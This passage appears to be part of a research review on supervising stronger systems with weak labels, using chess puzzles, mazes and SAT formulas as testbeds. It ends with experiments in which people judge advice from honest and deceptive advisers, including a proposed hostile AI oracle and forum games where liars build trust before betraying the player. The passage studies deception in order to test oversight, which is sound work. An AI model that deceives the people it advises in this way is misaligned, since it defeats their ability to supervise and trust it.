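A more realistic version would train the trust function on questions people can answer and apply it to questions they cannot. The researchers came closer to this in mathematics, where they trained the function on one set of problems and used it to select labels for a harder set. Only 69 percent of the labels it kept were right, compared with 95 percent in chess, but the students still improved about 90 percent as much as they did with correct labels. The trust function worked less well when the kind of task changed, for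 example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Correct labels also help with deciding how many weak labels to keep. Suppose an experimenter checks n labels above some trust score and finds that a share r of them are wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper limit on the true error rate:

upper limit = r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. With 1,000 checked labels, an observed error rate of 5 percent and δ = 0.05, the limit is 8.9 percent. The experimenter can lower the trust score until the limit reaches the highest error rate they will accept. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did this with a limit of 10 percent and kept 16 percent of the labels, and the true error rate stayed below the limit. However, the formula holds for a single score chosen in advance, so trying many scores weakens the guarantee. The checked labels must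 also come from the questions the student will train on, which people may be unable to check.

### Playing better than the training games

A student can also surpass its supervisors if there are many of them and their mistakes differ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a language model on records of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in those games. They proved that *low-temperature sampling* can produce this effect.

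A language model gives each possible move a probability. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves with those probabilities. At a temperature of T, its chance of picking a move with probability p is proportional to p^(1/T), so lowering the temperature makes it pick the most likely move more often.

Suppose that in a given position each player has a 40 percent chance of playing the best move and a 10 percent chance of playing each of six bad moves. A model that imitates the players perfectly also plays the best move 40 percent of the time. Sampled at a temperature of 0.5, the model plays the best move 73 percent of the time, and near zero it nearly always does. Lowering the temperature is like taking a vote among the players, where the best move wins because the mistakes are split among several moves.

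If the other 60 percent of the players all make the same mistake, the model finds the best move only 31 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and almost never at a temperature near zero. The method therefore works only if the best move is more common than any single mistake in enough positions to outweigh the others. A vote among weak players can remove careless errors, but it cannot find a move that hardly any of them would have played. This limit may be why the model beat its players only sometimes.

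The puzzle experiments offer less opportunity to average out errors. Burns and colleagues took each label from one supervisor, which always gave its most likely move, so any averaging had already happened. The errors that remain are the supervisor's consistent ones, which lowering the student's temperature cannot average out.

### None of the students passed human level

Every puzzle in these experiments came from a collection that people solve for practice. The best student trained on weak labels in *Trust Functions* found the first move in 48.2 percent of the puzzles. On Lichess's scale, a person who solved about half of a random selection would be rated about the same as a typical puzzle, but would have to find every move of each solution. Zhang and colleagues compared their model only with the players it had learned from, and a model can beat a group of weak players while still being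 much worse than a strong one.

These experiments therefore show that students can surpass weak supervisors on tasks many people can do. They would be more informative if today's strongest models could attempt positions that people find very hard.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 new positions, is harder than a typical set from Lichess. Each game used to produce the positions began with six random moves by each side, after which Stockfish played both sides at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish then looked for positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. A filter removed positions where the answer was to capture an undefended piece or to take a valuable piece with a less valuable one. About one in five games produced a usable position. Since the positions appear nowhere else, a model cannot have memorized the answers.

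Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles. Players with US ratings of 2400 and 2035 both solved 75 percent. Players rated 2265 and 1700 solved 50 and 47 percent, respectively, and one with an online rating of 2000 solved 40 percent. The strongest player averaged two minutes per puzzle. Grandmasters with an hour per puzzle would presumably do much better, so these puzzles are hard but not beyond human ability.

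General models have improved quickly on this benchmark. When Epoch AI published it in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40 percent. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among 55 models with 64 percent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The puzzles given to people were somewhat harder than the rest, and models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them. Subtracting that difference would put GPT-5.6 Sol at about 59 percent, above three of the five players and below the other two. But each person was given only 20 puzzles, so a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about 10 points, and the model may have been level with the best two.

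In October 2026, Epoch AI changed how models submit their answers and reran the tests. It describes the new scores as broadly similar but not exactly comparable, so the July figure is only a rough guide to current models.

### Specialist networks

General models are still far weaker than specialist networks over whole games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) introduces Queen, a four-billion-parameter model from Princeton, and rates it at 2697 on the Lichess scale after 32 games against engines. Google's Gemini was more than 450 points lower, below about 2250, and OpenAI's Sol was more than 600 points lower, below about 2100. With a 450-point advantage, Queen should score about 93 percent.

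Queen contains a network from Leela Chess Zero that processes the board and a small language model that turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026), the Leela network alone rates 2987, while the language model alone rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The figures for the language model may be a mix-up, because the paper attributes the 32 losses to a model called C1-4B. In any case, Queen's skill depends heavily on Leela.

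Seven rounds of training with search raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, although one round lowered it by about 100 points. Queen is still rated 290 points below the Leela network and should score only about 16 percent in games against it. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* attributes the gap to the difficulty of putting the network's knowledge into words.

Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest network on Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. Without any search, it reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. Its supervisor was a superhuman engine, so its strength isn't evidence about weak supervision. But it shows that a student can be strong enough for a much harder test of weak supervision than the ones researchers have run.

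### What a test beyond human level would need

An experimenter would first need positions that strong players have tried and failed to solve. A program like Epoch AI's could produce the candidates. Some of one group's failures would be bad luck, so relying on that group alone would exaggerate how hard the positions are. A second group should therefore try the positions the first group failed to solve.

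The supervisor would be a person, or a network trained to play like one. The experimenter would choose test positions that the supervisor nearly always gets wrong, so its labels on similar positions would be almost useless for training. The student would have to train on positions the supervisor can sometimes solve and then be tested on harder ones, so its training data would both contain wrong labels and lack hard examples.

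Finding a suitable student is harder. The student must already have superhuman skill for weak labels to bring out, but if it gained that skill by training on Stockfish's moves, it has already seen the oracle's labels. A network like Leela's, which learned by playing against itself, avoids this problem, but it already outputs good moves, so nobody needs weak supervision to get them.

A system built like Queen, with a self-taught chess network joined to a language model, might work. The experimenter could train it only on club players' moves. If it then played like a club player, it would have learned to imitate its supervisors. If it played far better, the weak labels would have brought out knowledge that the supervisors lacked. Training the same system on engine moves would give an upper bound for comparison.

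Even this might be easier than the problem it represents. Leela's training organized its network around choosing good moves, so a language model might find the best move in it with little guidance. A general system's knowledge of other subjects may not be organized so conveniently. The experimenter could make the task harder by asking for something the network never learned to output, such as which of a player's last ten moves was the decisive mistake. An engine could still supply the answer by comparing its evaluations before and after each move.

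The test would also need to be much larger than current ones. With 100 positions, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 points, about the size of the gain from adding a chain to the trust function. With 2,500 positions, the standard error falls to 1 point. An engine can label that many in hours, but strong players would need months to attempt them all, so they would probably attempt only a random sample.

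## Training on easy instances and testing on hard ones

For some tasks, a program can produce both the questions and the answers. A few lines of code can generate a maze of any size and find the shortest path through it, and a SAT solver can label formulas with hundreds of variables, which nobody could work through by hand. An experimenter can therefore train a model on small instances and test it on much larger ones.

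These experiments isolate easy-to-hard generalization because all the training labels are correct. Most use small networks that start from random parameters, so, like the simulator experiments, they provide little evidence about large pretrained models. But they can show whether a network learns a rule that still works on harder instances.

### Running a network for longer

A *recurrent* network applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can run for more iterations on a hard problem than it did in training. An ordinary *feed-forward* network has a fixed number of layers. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, compared the two on three tasks:

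- **Prefix sums.** For each position in a string of bits, the network outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 100101 becomes 111001. The training strings had 32 bits and the main test strings 40 or 44.
- **Mazes.** The training mazes were 9×9 and the test mazes 13×13. An answer counted only if it marked exactly the right path.
- **Chess puzzles.** The networks trained on 600,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1385 and had to find the first move in puzzles rated above that.

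The 44-layer recurrent networks solved 31 percent of the 40-bit strings, and the 44-layer feed-forward networks solved 25 percent. When the recurrent networks ran for more iterations, without retraining, they solved more than 90 percent of the longer strings. Feed-forward networks with up to 528 layers never exceeded 53 percent. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and running them for five more iterations raised this to over 70 percent.

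Extra iterations helped much less in chess. The recurrent networks solved 92 percent of new puzzles from the easy range, compared with 84 percent for the feed-forward networks. On harder puzzles, they gained only modestly from running longer. Schwarzschild and colleagues had assumed that higher-rated puzzles need more computation, but they warn that the ratings may be a poor guide to this. A 13×13 maze has more squares to search than a 9×9 maze, but a chessboard always has 64, and a puzzle might have a high rating only because its solution looks unnatural to people.

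Recurrent networks can also get worse if they run for too long. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this *overthinking* and introduces two changes to prevent it. The first, *recall*, gives the network the original problem again at every iteration, so it does not lose the problem when errors build up in its working state. The second is a training method in which the network runs for a random number of iterations and is then rewarded for improving on that partial solution over a further random number. This discourages it from learning steps that work only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

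Networks with both changes trained on 32-bit strings and solved 97 percent of 512-bit strings, while the earlier design solved none. After training on 9×9 mazes, they solved 97 percent of 59×59 mazes and 74 percent of 201×201 mazes. Their answers had a single wrong pixel on 20 of the 100 largest mazes, and never more than seven. When Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's working state with one from a different maze, it still solved the maze it had been given. On chess puzzles just above the training range, the two changes added only about 4 points, but they prevented the drop in accuracy that the earlier design showed after about 70 iterations.

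*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) offers an explanation for why recall matters. A network that can run indefinitely needs to settle into a *fixed point*, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Labovich proves that without recall, under mild assumptions, a network's fixed points are almost always isolated from one another, and the problem only determines which one the network reaches. With recall, the fixed points can change with the problem.

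In Labovich's experiments, networks without recall solved no 512-bit strings after training on 32-bit strings, but they had some success on harder sudoku and chess puzzles. Longer strings change the size of the network's state, and with it the set of fixed points, whereas a sudoku grid or chessboard stays the same size. The same design can therefore fail completely on larger problems but partly succeed on harder ones of the same size.

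### Larger mazes and different mazes

The maze results seem to show that the network learned a general method. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this by changing other features of the mazes. In the original data, the starting point always had one exit, and the mazes had no loops.

Bansal and colleagues' network solved every test maze of the original kind, up to 99×99. When the starting point could have several exits, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. Making these mazes larger hardly changed the failure rate. When the mazes had loops, accuracy dropped steeply, and running the network for more than 30 iterations did not help.

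The network's errors suggest that it had learned something close to dead-end filling, a method that fills in every dead end in a maze, then any new dead ends this creates, until only the route remains. This works in a maze without loops, but it leaves every loop in place. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8 percent of 143,000 test mazes, including many where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. But dead-end filling, unlike the network, is not affected by several exits at the start, so the network had learned only an approximation of it.

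Adding even a few mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, but it did not make the networks better at extrapolating. Knutson and colleagues treat the failures as a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. A test that varied only the size of the mazes would have missed these failures.

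### Learning to solve formulas from yes-or-no labels

Selsam and colleagues took a similar approach with NeuroSAT, the network they trained on a single yes-or-no answer from MiniSat for each formula. They produced the training formulas in pairs:

1. Add random clauses to a formula, checking with MiniSat after each one, until the formula becomes unsatisfiable.
2. Copy the formula and reverse one variable in the last clause, for example by changing "a" to "not a". The copy is satisfiable.

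Since the two formulas are otherwise identical, the network cannot tell them apart by counting clauses or variables. It represents each formula as a graph that links every clause to the variables and negated variables in it, and repeatedly passes information along the links. In training, the formulas had 10 to 40 variables, and the network ran for 26 iterations.

NeuroSAT correctly classified 85 percent of new formulas with 40 variables, including 96 percent of the unsatisfiable ones and 73 percent of the satisfiable ones. For 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, the researchers could also extract a satisfying assignment from the network's internal state, although the training labels had never included one. They sorted the network's representations of the variables and their negations into two clusters, then tried setting each cluster to true in turn.

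The network could also find solutions to much larger formulas. It solved under 10 percent of the satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when it ran for the number of iterations used in training, and 25 percent when it ran about four times as long. The researchers also encoded small graph problems as formulas, such as whether a graph can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points have the same color. NeuroSAT solved 85 percent of the 4,888 satisfiable ones.

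### Why a solution is better evidence than a yes

Random guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right in a balanced test, but a random assignment to 40 variables would satisfy all of the roughly 200 clauses far less than once in a million tries. A network that produces a satisfying assignment, which serves as a certificate, must therefore have largely solved the problem, whereas a correct yes could also come from some statistical clue in how the formulas were made.

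NeuroSAT's correct "no" answers are even weaker evidence. The network outputs "no" with low confidence until it finds a solution, and on an unsatisfiable formula it keeps searching, so its 96 percent accuracy on these formulas doesn't mean it can detect a contradiction. Selsam and colleagues trained a second network on unsatisfiable formulas that each contained one of three small contradictions. It reached 100 percent accuracy, but they think it may only have memorized the three patterns.

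In *G4SATBench*, Li, Guo and Si (2023) trained separate networks to judge whether a formula is satisfiable and to find a solution, and compared the results on seven families of formulas. On NeuroSAT-style formulas with 40 to 200 variables, the NeuroSAT design judged satisfiability correctly 78 percent of the time but found solutions for only 25 to 37 percent of the satisfiable formulas, depending on the training method.

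The gap was even wider for a family of formulas designed to resemble industrial problems, in which variables form communities. The yes-or-no network scored 99.6 percent, but a network trained to reproduce a solver's solutions found none. Many of these formulas have several solutions and the labels contained only one, so training penalized the network for moving toward any of the others. The same problem arises in chess when several moves are equally good and the label contains only one.

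Li and colleagues avoided this by training without solutions. The network gives each variable a number between 0 and 1, which works like the probability that the variable is true. For the clause "a or not b", the clause fails only if a is false and b is true, so with a at 0.9 and b at 0.2 its chance of failing is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ log(1 − chance that the clause fails)

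summed over all the clauses. Any valid solution brings this to zero. With this method, the network solved 71 percent of the satisfiable formulas in that family.

The networks appeared to solve formulas by greedy local search, changing many variables at once to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses. They sometimes settled on an assignment that left clauses unsatisfied, and they did not learn to backtrack from dead ends as modern solvers do.

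### Size, structure and the satisfiability threshold

Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, built a dataset to separate the effects of size from those of structure. They trained the NeuroSAT design on several subsets of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, each subset with different structural properties. Accuracy was about 95 percent on new formulas of the same size, but fell to between 65 and 74 percent on formulas with 40 to 100 variables and to between 54 and 59 percent on those with 100 to 200. Half of the test formulas were satisfiable, so a network that never called an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable could score 57 percent by recognizing 14 percent of the satisfiable ones.

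Another way to make a random formula harder is to change its ratio of clauses to variables. With few clauses, nearly every formula is satisfiable, and with many clauses, almost none is. Solvers usually struggle most near the *satisfiability threshold*, where the two outcomes are about equally likely. For formulas with three alternatives per clause and n variables, Li and colleagues place the threshold at

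number of clauses = 4.258n + 58.26 / n^(2/3)

This gives 4.65 clauses per variable when n is 20, and 4.27 when n is 200. Fu and colleagues trained a network at a ratio of about 4.7 and tested it at five ratios, always with 10 to 40 variables:

| Clauses per variable | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| 3.5 | 97.6 |
| 4.0 | 95.9 |
| 4.7 | 95.5 |
| 5.5 | 98.7 |
| 6.0 | 99.4 |

The network did worst at the ratio it had trained on, which is also the hardest for solvers, but by at most 4 points. Making the formulas larger had lowered its performance by almost 40 points. An experimenter who varied only the ratio would have concluded that this kind of network still performs well on harder instances.

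The type of problem also mattered. A different network, trained on NeuroSAT's kind of formula, scored about 90 percent on other small random formulas but was often close to chance on formulas that encode graph coloring. This result is not directly comparable to NeuroSAT's 85 percent on graph problems, because Selsam and colleagues kept only satisfiable formulas, ran the network for 512 iterations and counted the solutions it found, whereas Fu and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

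Li's and Fu's teams also tried adding to a formula the clauses that a solver had learned while working on it. In Fu and colleagues' test, a network trained on these expanded formulas scored 99.9 percent on expanded random formulas but 50 percent, no better than chance, on ordinary ones. The solver had already done much of the work, so the clauses it added to the problems probably leaked the answers.

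### Guiding a solver

A learned network can also guide a solver instead of replacing it. When a solver has no forced consequences left to follow, it has to *branch*, or pick a variable and guess its value. A bad guess slows the solver down but does not make the final answer wrong.

Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-ACT*, trained a network to make some of these choices. They stopped the solver CaDiCaL at various points, tried up to 16 different branches from each, and let the solver continue. They ranked one branch above another if, for example, the solver finished after doing no more work on any of four measures and less on at least one. If the evidence conflicted, they left the pair unranked.

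They trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables and then used the same networks on formulas with 200 to 400 (200 to 300 in the third family below). CaDiCaL could consult the network at most three times per formula. The table shows the reduction in *conflicts*, the contradictions a solver runs into during its search:

| Family of formulas | Training sizes (percent) | Larger sizes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
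| NeuroSAT's random pairs | 38.0 | 28.2 |
| Variables grouped in communities | 11.1 | 3.7 |
| Some variables much more common than others | 33.2 | 3.9 |

How well the network generalized to larger formulas in the last family depends on the measure. On the median formula, it roughly halved the number of forced consequences the solver had to work out, at both the training sizes and the larger sizes. Across all the larger formulas together, it reduced that number by only 3.6 percent. A few very difficult formulas probably account for most of the total, and the network seems to have helped little with those. The total is more informative here than the median for testing supervision on hard questions, because it gives more weight to the formulas that took the most work.

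Reducing conflicts also does not always save time. CaDiCaL often solves formulas of the training sizes in milliseconds, and consulting the network took longer than the time it saved. Sun and colleagues trained a separate network on older SAT Competition problems and tested it on 1,200 newer ones. CaDiCaL solved 773 of them with the network and 768 without it, and the network reduced the total time on problems solved both ways by about 10 percent.

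### What high chess scores can hide

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) examined whether language models' scores on chess puzzles are evidence that the models understand chess. Tang trained KinGPT, a small, 25-million-parameter language model, only on pairs of positions and best moves. It could only name a move.

The strongest version, trained on 13 million puzzle positions and some engine games, found the first move in 70.3 percent of puzzles covering 20 themes. C1-4B, which is about 160 times larger and was trained to explain its moves, scored 53.6 percent in its developers' own tests. The models were not tested on the same puzzles, but the gap is much larger than the sampling error. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains such scores.

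This is strong evidence that a high puzzle score does not require a broad understanding of chess. It is weaker evidence about how the larger models find their moves, since two models can reach similar scores in different ways. KinGPT must have learned patterns that apply to similar new positions rather than just memorizing the answers, because Tang removed the test positions from its training data.

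It is less clear how far those patterns extend. A model trained only on positions from games between Stockfish and weaker versions of itself found the best move in 2.2 percent of positions from checkmate puzzles, compared with 81.7 percent for a model trained only on puzzles. This comparison cannot show whether skill at games carries over to puzzles, because the first model had not learned the rules well enough. It had only about 55,000 training positions, and just 28 percent of its answers were legal moves.

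KinGPT's results also depend on how one measures difficulty. It found the first move in 85 percent of mate-in-one puzzles and 83 percent of mate-in-two puzzles, so the extra move seemed to make almost no difference. Its accuracy varied much more by theme, from 91 percent for back-rank checkmates to 48 percent for puzzles about trapping a piece. A test that measured difficulty only by the length of the checkmate would have made its accuracy look far more even.

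Scores can also depend on the wording of the question. In earlier tests by its developers, the accuracy of ChessGPT, a language model with three billion parameters, rose from 26.5 to 71.4 percent when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. In Tang's test, telling the model how many moves it needed for checkmate raised its accuracy only from 27.9 to 30.5 percent. The same hint increased the share of legal moves from one general model and reduced it for another. An experimenter should therefore check that a model can answer easy puzzles in the same format before concluding that it fails on hard ones.

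### Choosing a scale of difficulty

These experiments use four main scales, each with its own weakness as a test of supervision:

| Scale | What increases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Bits, squares or variables | A larger instance may only need more of the same steps |
| Search depth or effort | Moves before checkmate, or conflicts in a solver | Effort depends on the solver, and a deep solution may follow a familiar pattern |
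| Closeness to the satisfiability threshold | Uncertainty about whether a random formula has a solution | Small formulas are easy even at the threshold |
| Human rating | How often people fail | It cannot rank problems that nobody solves |

Size is the easiest kind of difficulty to increase, but larger problems are not always beyond human ability. A patient person could work out a 512-bit prefix sum with a pencil by switching between 0 and 1 at every 1 in the string. A network's success on such strings shows that it can apply a rule many times without making mistakes. Finding a solution to a random formula with 200 variables near the threshold is a better test of whether a model can answer questions people cannot.

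The choice of difficulty scale determines which examples count as easy enough for training. In chess, puzzle ratings agree only loosely with measures based on engine search, so the lower-rated half of a puzzle collection would contain many puzzles that are hard by search depth. A student trained on that half might do well on highly rated puzzles because it had already trained on ones that require deep search. For a test of supervision, the most relevant scale is the one on which the supervisor's answers become unreliable. An experimenter can measure this by having the supervisor attempt a sample at each level.

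Varying two kinds of difficulty in the same experiment makes a failure easier to interpret. For example, after training a network on small mazes without loops, an experimenter could test it on small mazes with loops, large mazes without loops, and large mazes with loops. If the network fails on small mazes with loops, its failure on large mazes with loops doesn't show whether it can handle larger mazes.

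## People judging advice from stronger players and engines

A person can also supervise a stronger system by asking it for advice and deciding whether to follow it, without labeling any training data. In a chess version, a weak player gets recommendations from stronger players or engines, some of them dishonest, and picks a move. An engine, which the player cannot consult, later scores the move.

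Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed an experiment in which a chess player receives advice from an "oracle", an AI that can affect the world only through the messages it sends. At the start of a game, the player randomly gets either a friendly adviser or one designed to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which adviser it is. The odds are bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it, so the adviser is useful only to a player who can tell some of the good advice from the bad.

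Miller and colleagues suggested that the player, the two advisers and an opponent could all be AI systems trained by self-play, as AlphaZero was. The player and the opponent would be equally strong without advice, so any advantage would come from the adviser. People could later take over as the player. Researchers could measure the lowest chance of a friendly adviser at which the player still listens. It would be worse if players stopped listening below 40 percent than if they stopped below 20 percent.

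Following advice can make sense even for someone who cannot judge it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and there is a 20 percent chance that the adviser is friendly. Obeying finds the prize at least 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Because a chess player in a nearly lost position is in a similar situation, Miller and colleagues would track the player's estimated winning chances to see whether the player was weighing the advice or just had nothing to lose. They would also have the player choose a move before hearing the advice, to see whether the advice changed the player's choice.

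A hostile adviser needs moves that look good to the player but fail several moves later. An engine built only to win would be bad at choosing them, because what looks good depends on how people see chess. A friendly adviser may struggle to convince the player, because the best move can look absurd and a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can. Miller and colleagues only proposed the experiment and left others to build the advisers.

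### Two games of Deception Chess

People acted as the advisers in a small experiment on the online forum LessWrong. Zane (2023), who organized it, describes the first game in *Deception Chess*. Alex, the player, was at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US rating scale. His three advisers, one of whom was Zane, were at about 1500 to 1600. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make him lose. The opponent was a Chess.com program that Zane put at 1200 to 1300. If the gap was 400 points, Alex's expected score without advice would have been about 9 percent.

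Alex won. Asked afterward who had been honest, he put 70 percent on Aphyer, who was one of the liars.

The game shows how he came to believe this. At move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, supported moving the queen to d5. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, privately thought this was clearly the best move, so he made up a worry that the queen could get trapped there and suggested that Zane was plotting to help the opponent. Alex played a more cautious queen move. When the players checked the game with an engine, they found that the queen really could have been trapped on d5, which might have lost Alex the game, and that the cautious move was best.

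Alex's trust in Aphyer was reasonable given the quality of the advice. Honest advisers at this level are often wrong, which makes them hard to tell from liars. A superhuman adviser would make far fewer mistakes, but the player would be less able to follow its reasons.

Alex says he mostly judged the moves and not the people. He took it as a strong signal when all three advisers agreed, and he avoided anything that looked risky. This helped him at move 21, but it also made him reject a sacrifice near the end that Zane honestly, and perhaps correctly, thought was winning. Zane wondered afterward whether he should have kept quiet about moves that were bound to look suspicious.

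The win is weak evidence that people can resist deception, because the liars gave mostly good advice. Aphyer planned to build trust first and betray Alex later, but Alex's opponent gave away a pawn for nothing and collapsed before Aphyer got the chance. Aphyer thinks he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if the game had lasted another 15 moves.

The skill gap was wider in the second game, in which the player was new to chess and the advisers were all rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. Again, two of the three advisers were lying, and the player lost. On move 22 a dishonest adviser urged him to take a rook, while the honest one insisted this was a horrible blunder. Worried about running out of time, the player took the rook and lost his queen. The advisers could not discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser struggled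 to show that his were the ones that applied.

The player also misread chess notation, and once moved a different pawn from the one the advisers suggested. Zane regarded the confusion and the short time limit as flaws in the test. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who get advice from a superhuman AI will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should anticipate this and help. Another replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even if all the advisers were honest, and that nobody would give the job of aligning AI to someone who had never written a line of code. The first commenter thought it plausible that everyone alive is about as ignorant as that beginner of the skills the job will need.

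A control game, with the same beginner and three honest advisers, could have settled part of this dispute. If the beginner had lost that game too, the result could be explained without the liars. But Zane organized only two games, and neither had a control.

The two games show that winning and spotting the liar are separate skills. Alex won while trusting a liar. The beginner lost, but afterward he was sure one of the liars had lied, and when he learned there were two, he correctly picked the other with 90 percent confidence. An experimenter should score both skills. It would also help to have an engine score every choice the player makes, since the two games contained about 70 decisions but only two results.

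### A public test with two positions

Later that month, in *AI debate*, Willis (2023) invited readers of the same forum to judge two positions. He wrote both advisers' arguments and knew the engine's evaluations.

In one position, readers saw a finished debate about Black's next move. The honest adviser wanted to move the queen to c5, and the dishonest one wanted to trade queens. Five readers gave an answer:

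| Reader's approximate rating | Choice |
|---|---|
| 2100 (US scale) | Queen trade |
| 1900 (Chess.com) | Queen trade |
| 1450 (Chess.com) | Queen trade |
| 1400 (Chess.com) | Leaned toward the honest adviser |
| Not given | Queen to c5, with about 60 percent confidence |

The reader rated 1450 first sided with the honest adviser, but switched because that adviser's main line was too long to check and so seemed deceptive. The last reader chose correctly for a reason unrelated to the debate. This reader thought the queen trade looked like a move a person would think of, so the other move had probably come from an engine.

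This position was a poor choice for a test, as Willis acknowledged. The queen trade also leaves Black better off, so the readers who chose it made only a small mistake. The strongest reader was also a better player than Willis, who wrote the advice.

The gap between the two advisers' moves was much larger in the other position. The honest adviser recommended a quiet pawn move that kept White's advantage of about two pawns. The dishonest adviser's more aggressive pawn move left White about two pawns behind. By Lichess's formula, choosing the aggressive move lowers White's winning chances from 68 to 32 percent. Readers could question both advisers, but the advisers did not respond to each other.

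One reader questioned the two advisers at length and tried a bluff, saying that he trusted neither and would choose between two moves of his own. Willis, who was writing for both advisers, saw through it. The reader finally trusted the liar, with 75 percent confidence. He would have done better to ignore the advice, since either of his own moves would have kept the game level.

The reader had asked the honest adviser about several lines, but not the one that refuted the liar's move. Afterward he said that he would never have found it himself, and that even six moves into it he could not see why Black was winning. If the honest adviser had been allowed to speak up, the reader would at least have known which line to examine, though he might not have believed the adviser.

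### Telling better advice from worse

When a player follows a liar, it may be because the liar was persuasive, or because the player cannot tell strong moves from weak ones in the first place. Muireall, a commenter on LessWrong, proposed a baseline that would separate the two, using two honest engines of different strength:

1. Play a series of games with advice from an engine of about your own strength, to get a rating for yourself and the engine together.
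2. Do the same with stronger and stronger engines.
3. Play with two engines at once, without knowing which is better. In one version you see only each engine's top move and score, in another you also see the lines it expects, and in a third you can use the engines however you like, even playing them against each other.
4. Repeat with other pairs.

A player who can tell the engines apart should do about as well as with the better one alone. If each move contributes a little to the result, a player who guesses should do about midway between how they would do with each engine alone. If rare blunders decide games, the weaker engine's blunders will decide many of them, and the player's results will be closer to those with the weaker engine alone.

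If every move matters a little, a single move provides almost no evidence of which engine is better. Over n independent moves, the difference in quality grows with n but the noise grows only with √n, so the evidence from one move is 1/√30 as strong as that from a 30-move game. An engine rated 300 points above another should score about 85 percent in full games. On a single move, its advantage shrinks to the equivalent of about 55 points, and it would come out ahead only 58 percent of the time. If blunders decide games instead, most moves provide no evidence, but a few provide as much as a whole game.

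Muireall also wondered whether people might side with the weaker engine because its moves are more like their own. That would be a serious problem for human supervision even if every adviser were honest. Muireall did not run the experiment, but a study of tournament players tested something close to part of it.

For *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice* (2024), Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul recruited 103 players at tournaments in Lebanon and analyzed the answers of 102. Each player evaluated 20 positions from real games by choosing one of four scores: 2.4 or 0.7 pawns in favor of White or of Black. The players had eight minutes for ten positions. They then saw an adviser's answers to the same ten and had four minutes to revise their own. One randomly chosen answer earned $10 if it matched the engine's evaluation.

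The strong adviser was an International Master rated 2335, higher than any of the participants, who got 75 percent of the positions right. The weak adviser was an unrated casual player who got 15 percent right, which is worse than guessing. Half of the participants knew which adviser they were hearing from. The others knew only that it was equally likely to be either. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for both groups together:

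| Participants | Before advice | After weak advice | After strong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.8 | 38.4 | 50.8 |
| Lower-rated half | 31.2 | 26.1 | 42.5 |

Strong advice helped, but much less than it could have. Anyone who always copied the master would have scored 75 percent. When participants knew the advice came from him and disagreed with it, the higher-rated half kept their own answer 53 percent of the time and the lower-rated half 47 percent. Bouacida and colleagues estimate that the higher-rated players would have gained another 22 percentage points, and the lower-rated players another 30, if they had used advice whenever it was likely to be better than their own judgment.

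Participants who did not know which adviser they had showed no sign of telling good advice from bad, even though one adviser was right five times as often as the other. Comparing the advice with their own answers gave them little evidence. Before seeing any advice, the higher-rated players had chosen the same answer as the master in about four positions in ten, and the same answer as the casual player in about three in ten. The difference was even smaller for the lower-rated players. A participant would need far more than ten answers to judge an adviser by how often the two of them agreed.

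As in the example with the doors, the lower-rated players would have gained from following an adviser they could not identify. These advisers were right 45 percent of the time on average, compared with 31 percent for the players. But when the players disagreed with an adviser, they kept their own answer 64 percent of the time.

Neither adviser was trying to deceive anyone, and neither gave reasons, so the study does not show how people would respond to a persuasive argument. The answer key is also less certain than the researchers suggest, because Stockfish's developers have changed its scale considerably, while the researchers say that modern engines give nearly identical scores. If a score of 2.4 came from a version just before the 2022 rescaling, it would be about 1.4 on the new scale, which is closer to 0.7 than to 2.4. Still, the master's 75 percent suggests that the key was good enough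 to separate strong judgment from weak.

### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

People can judge advice more easily if they can learn from it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four top grandmasters who had held world championship titles.

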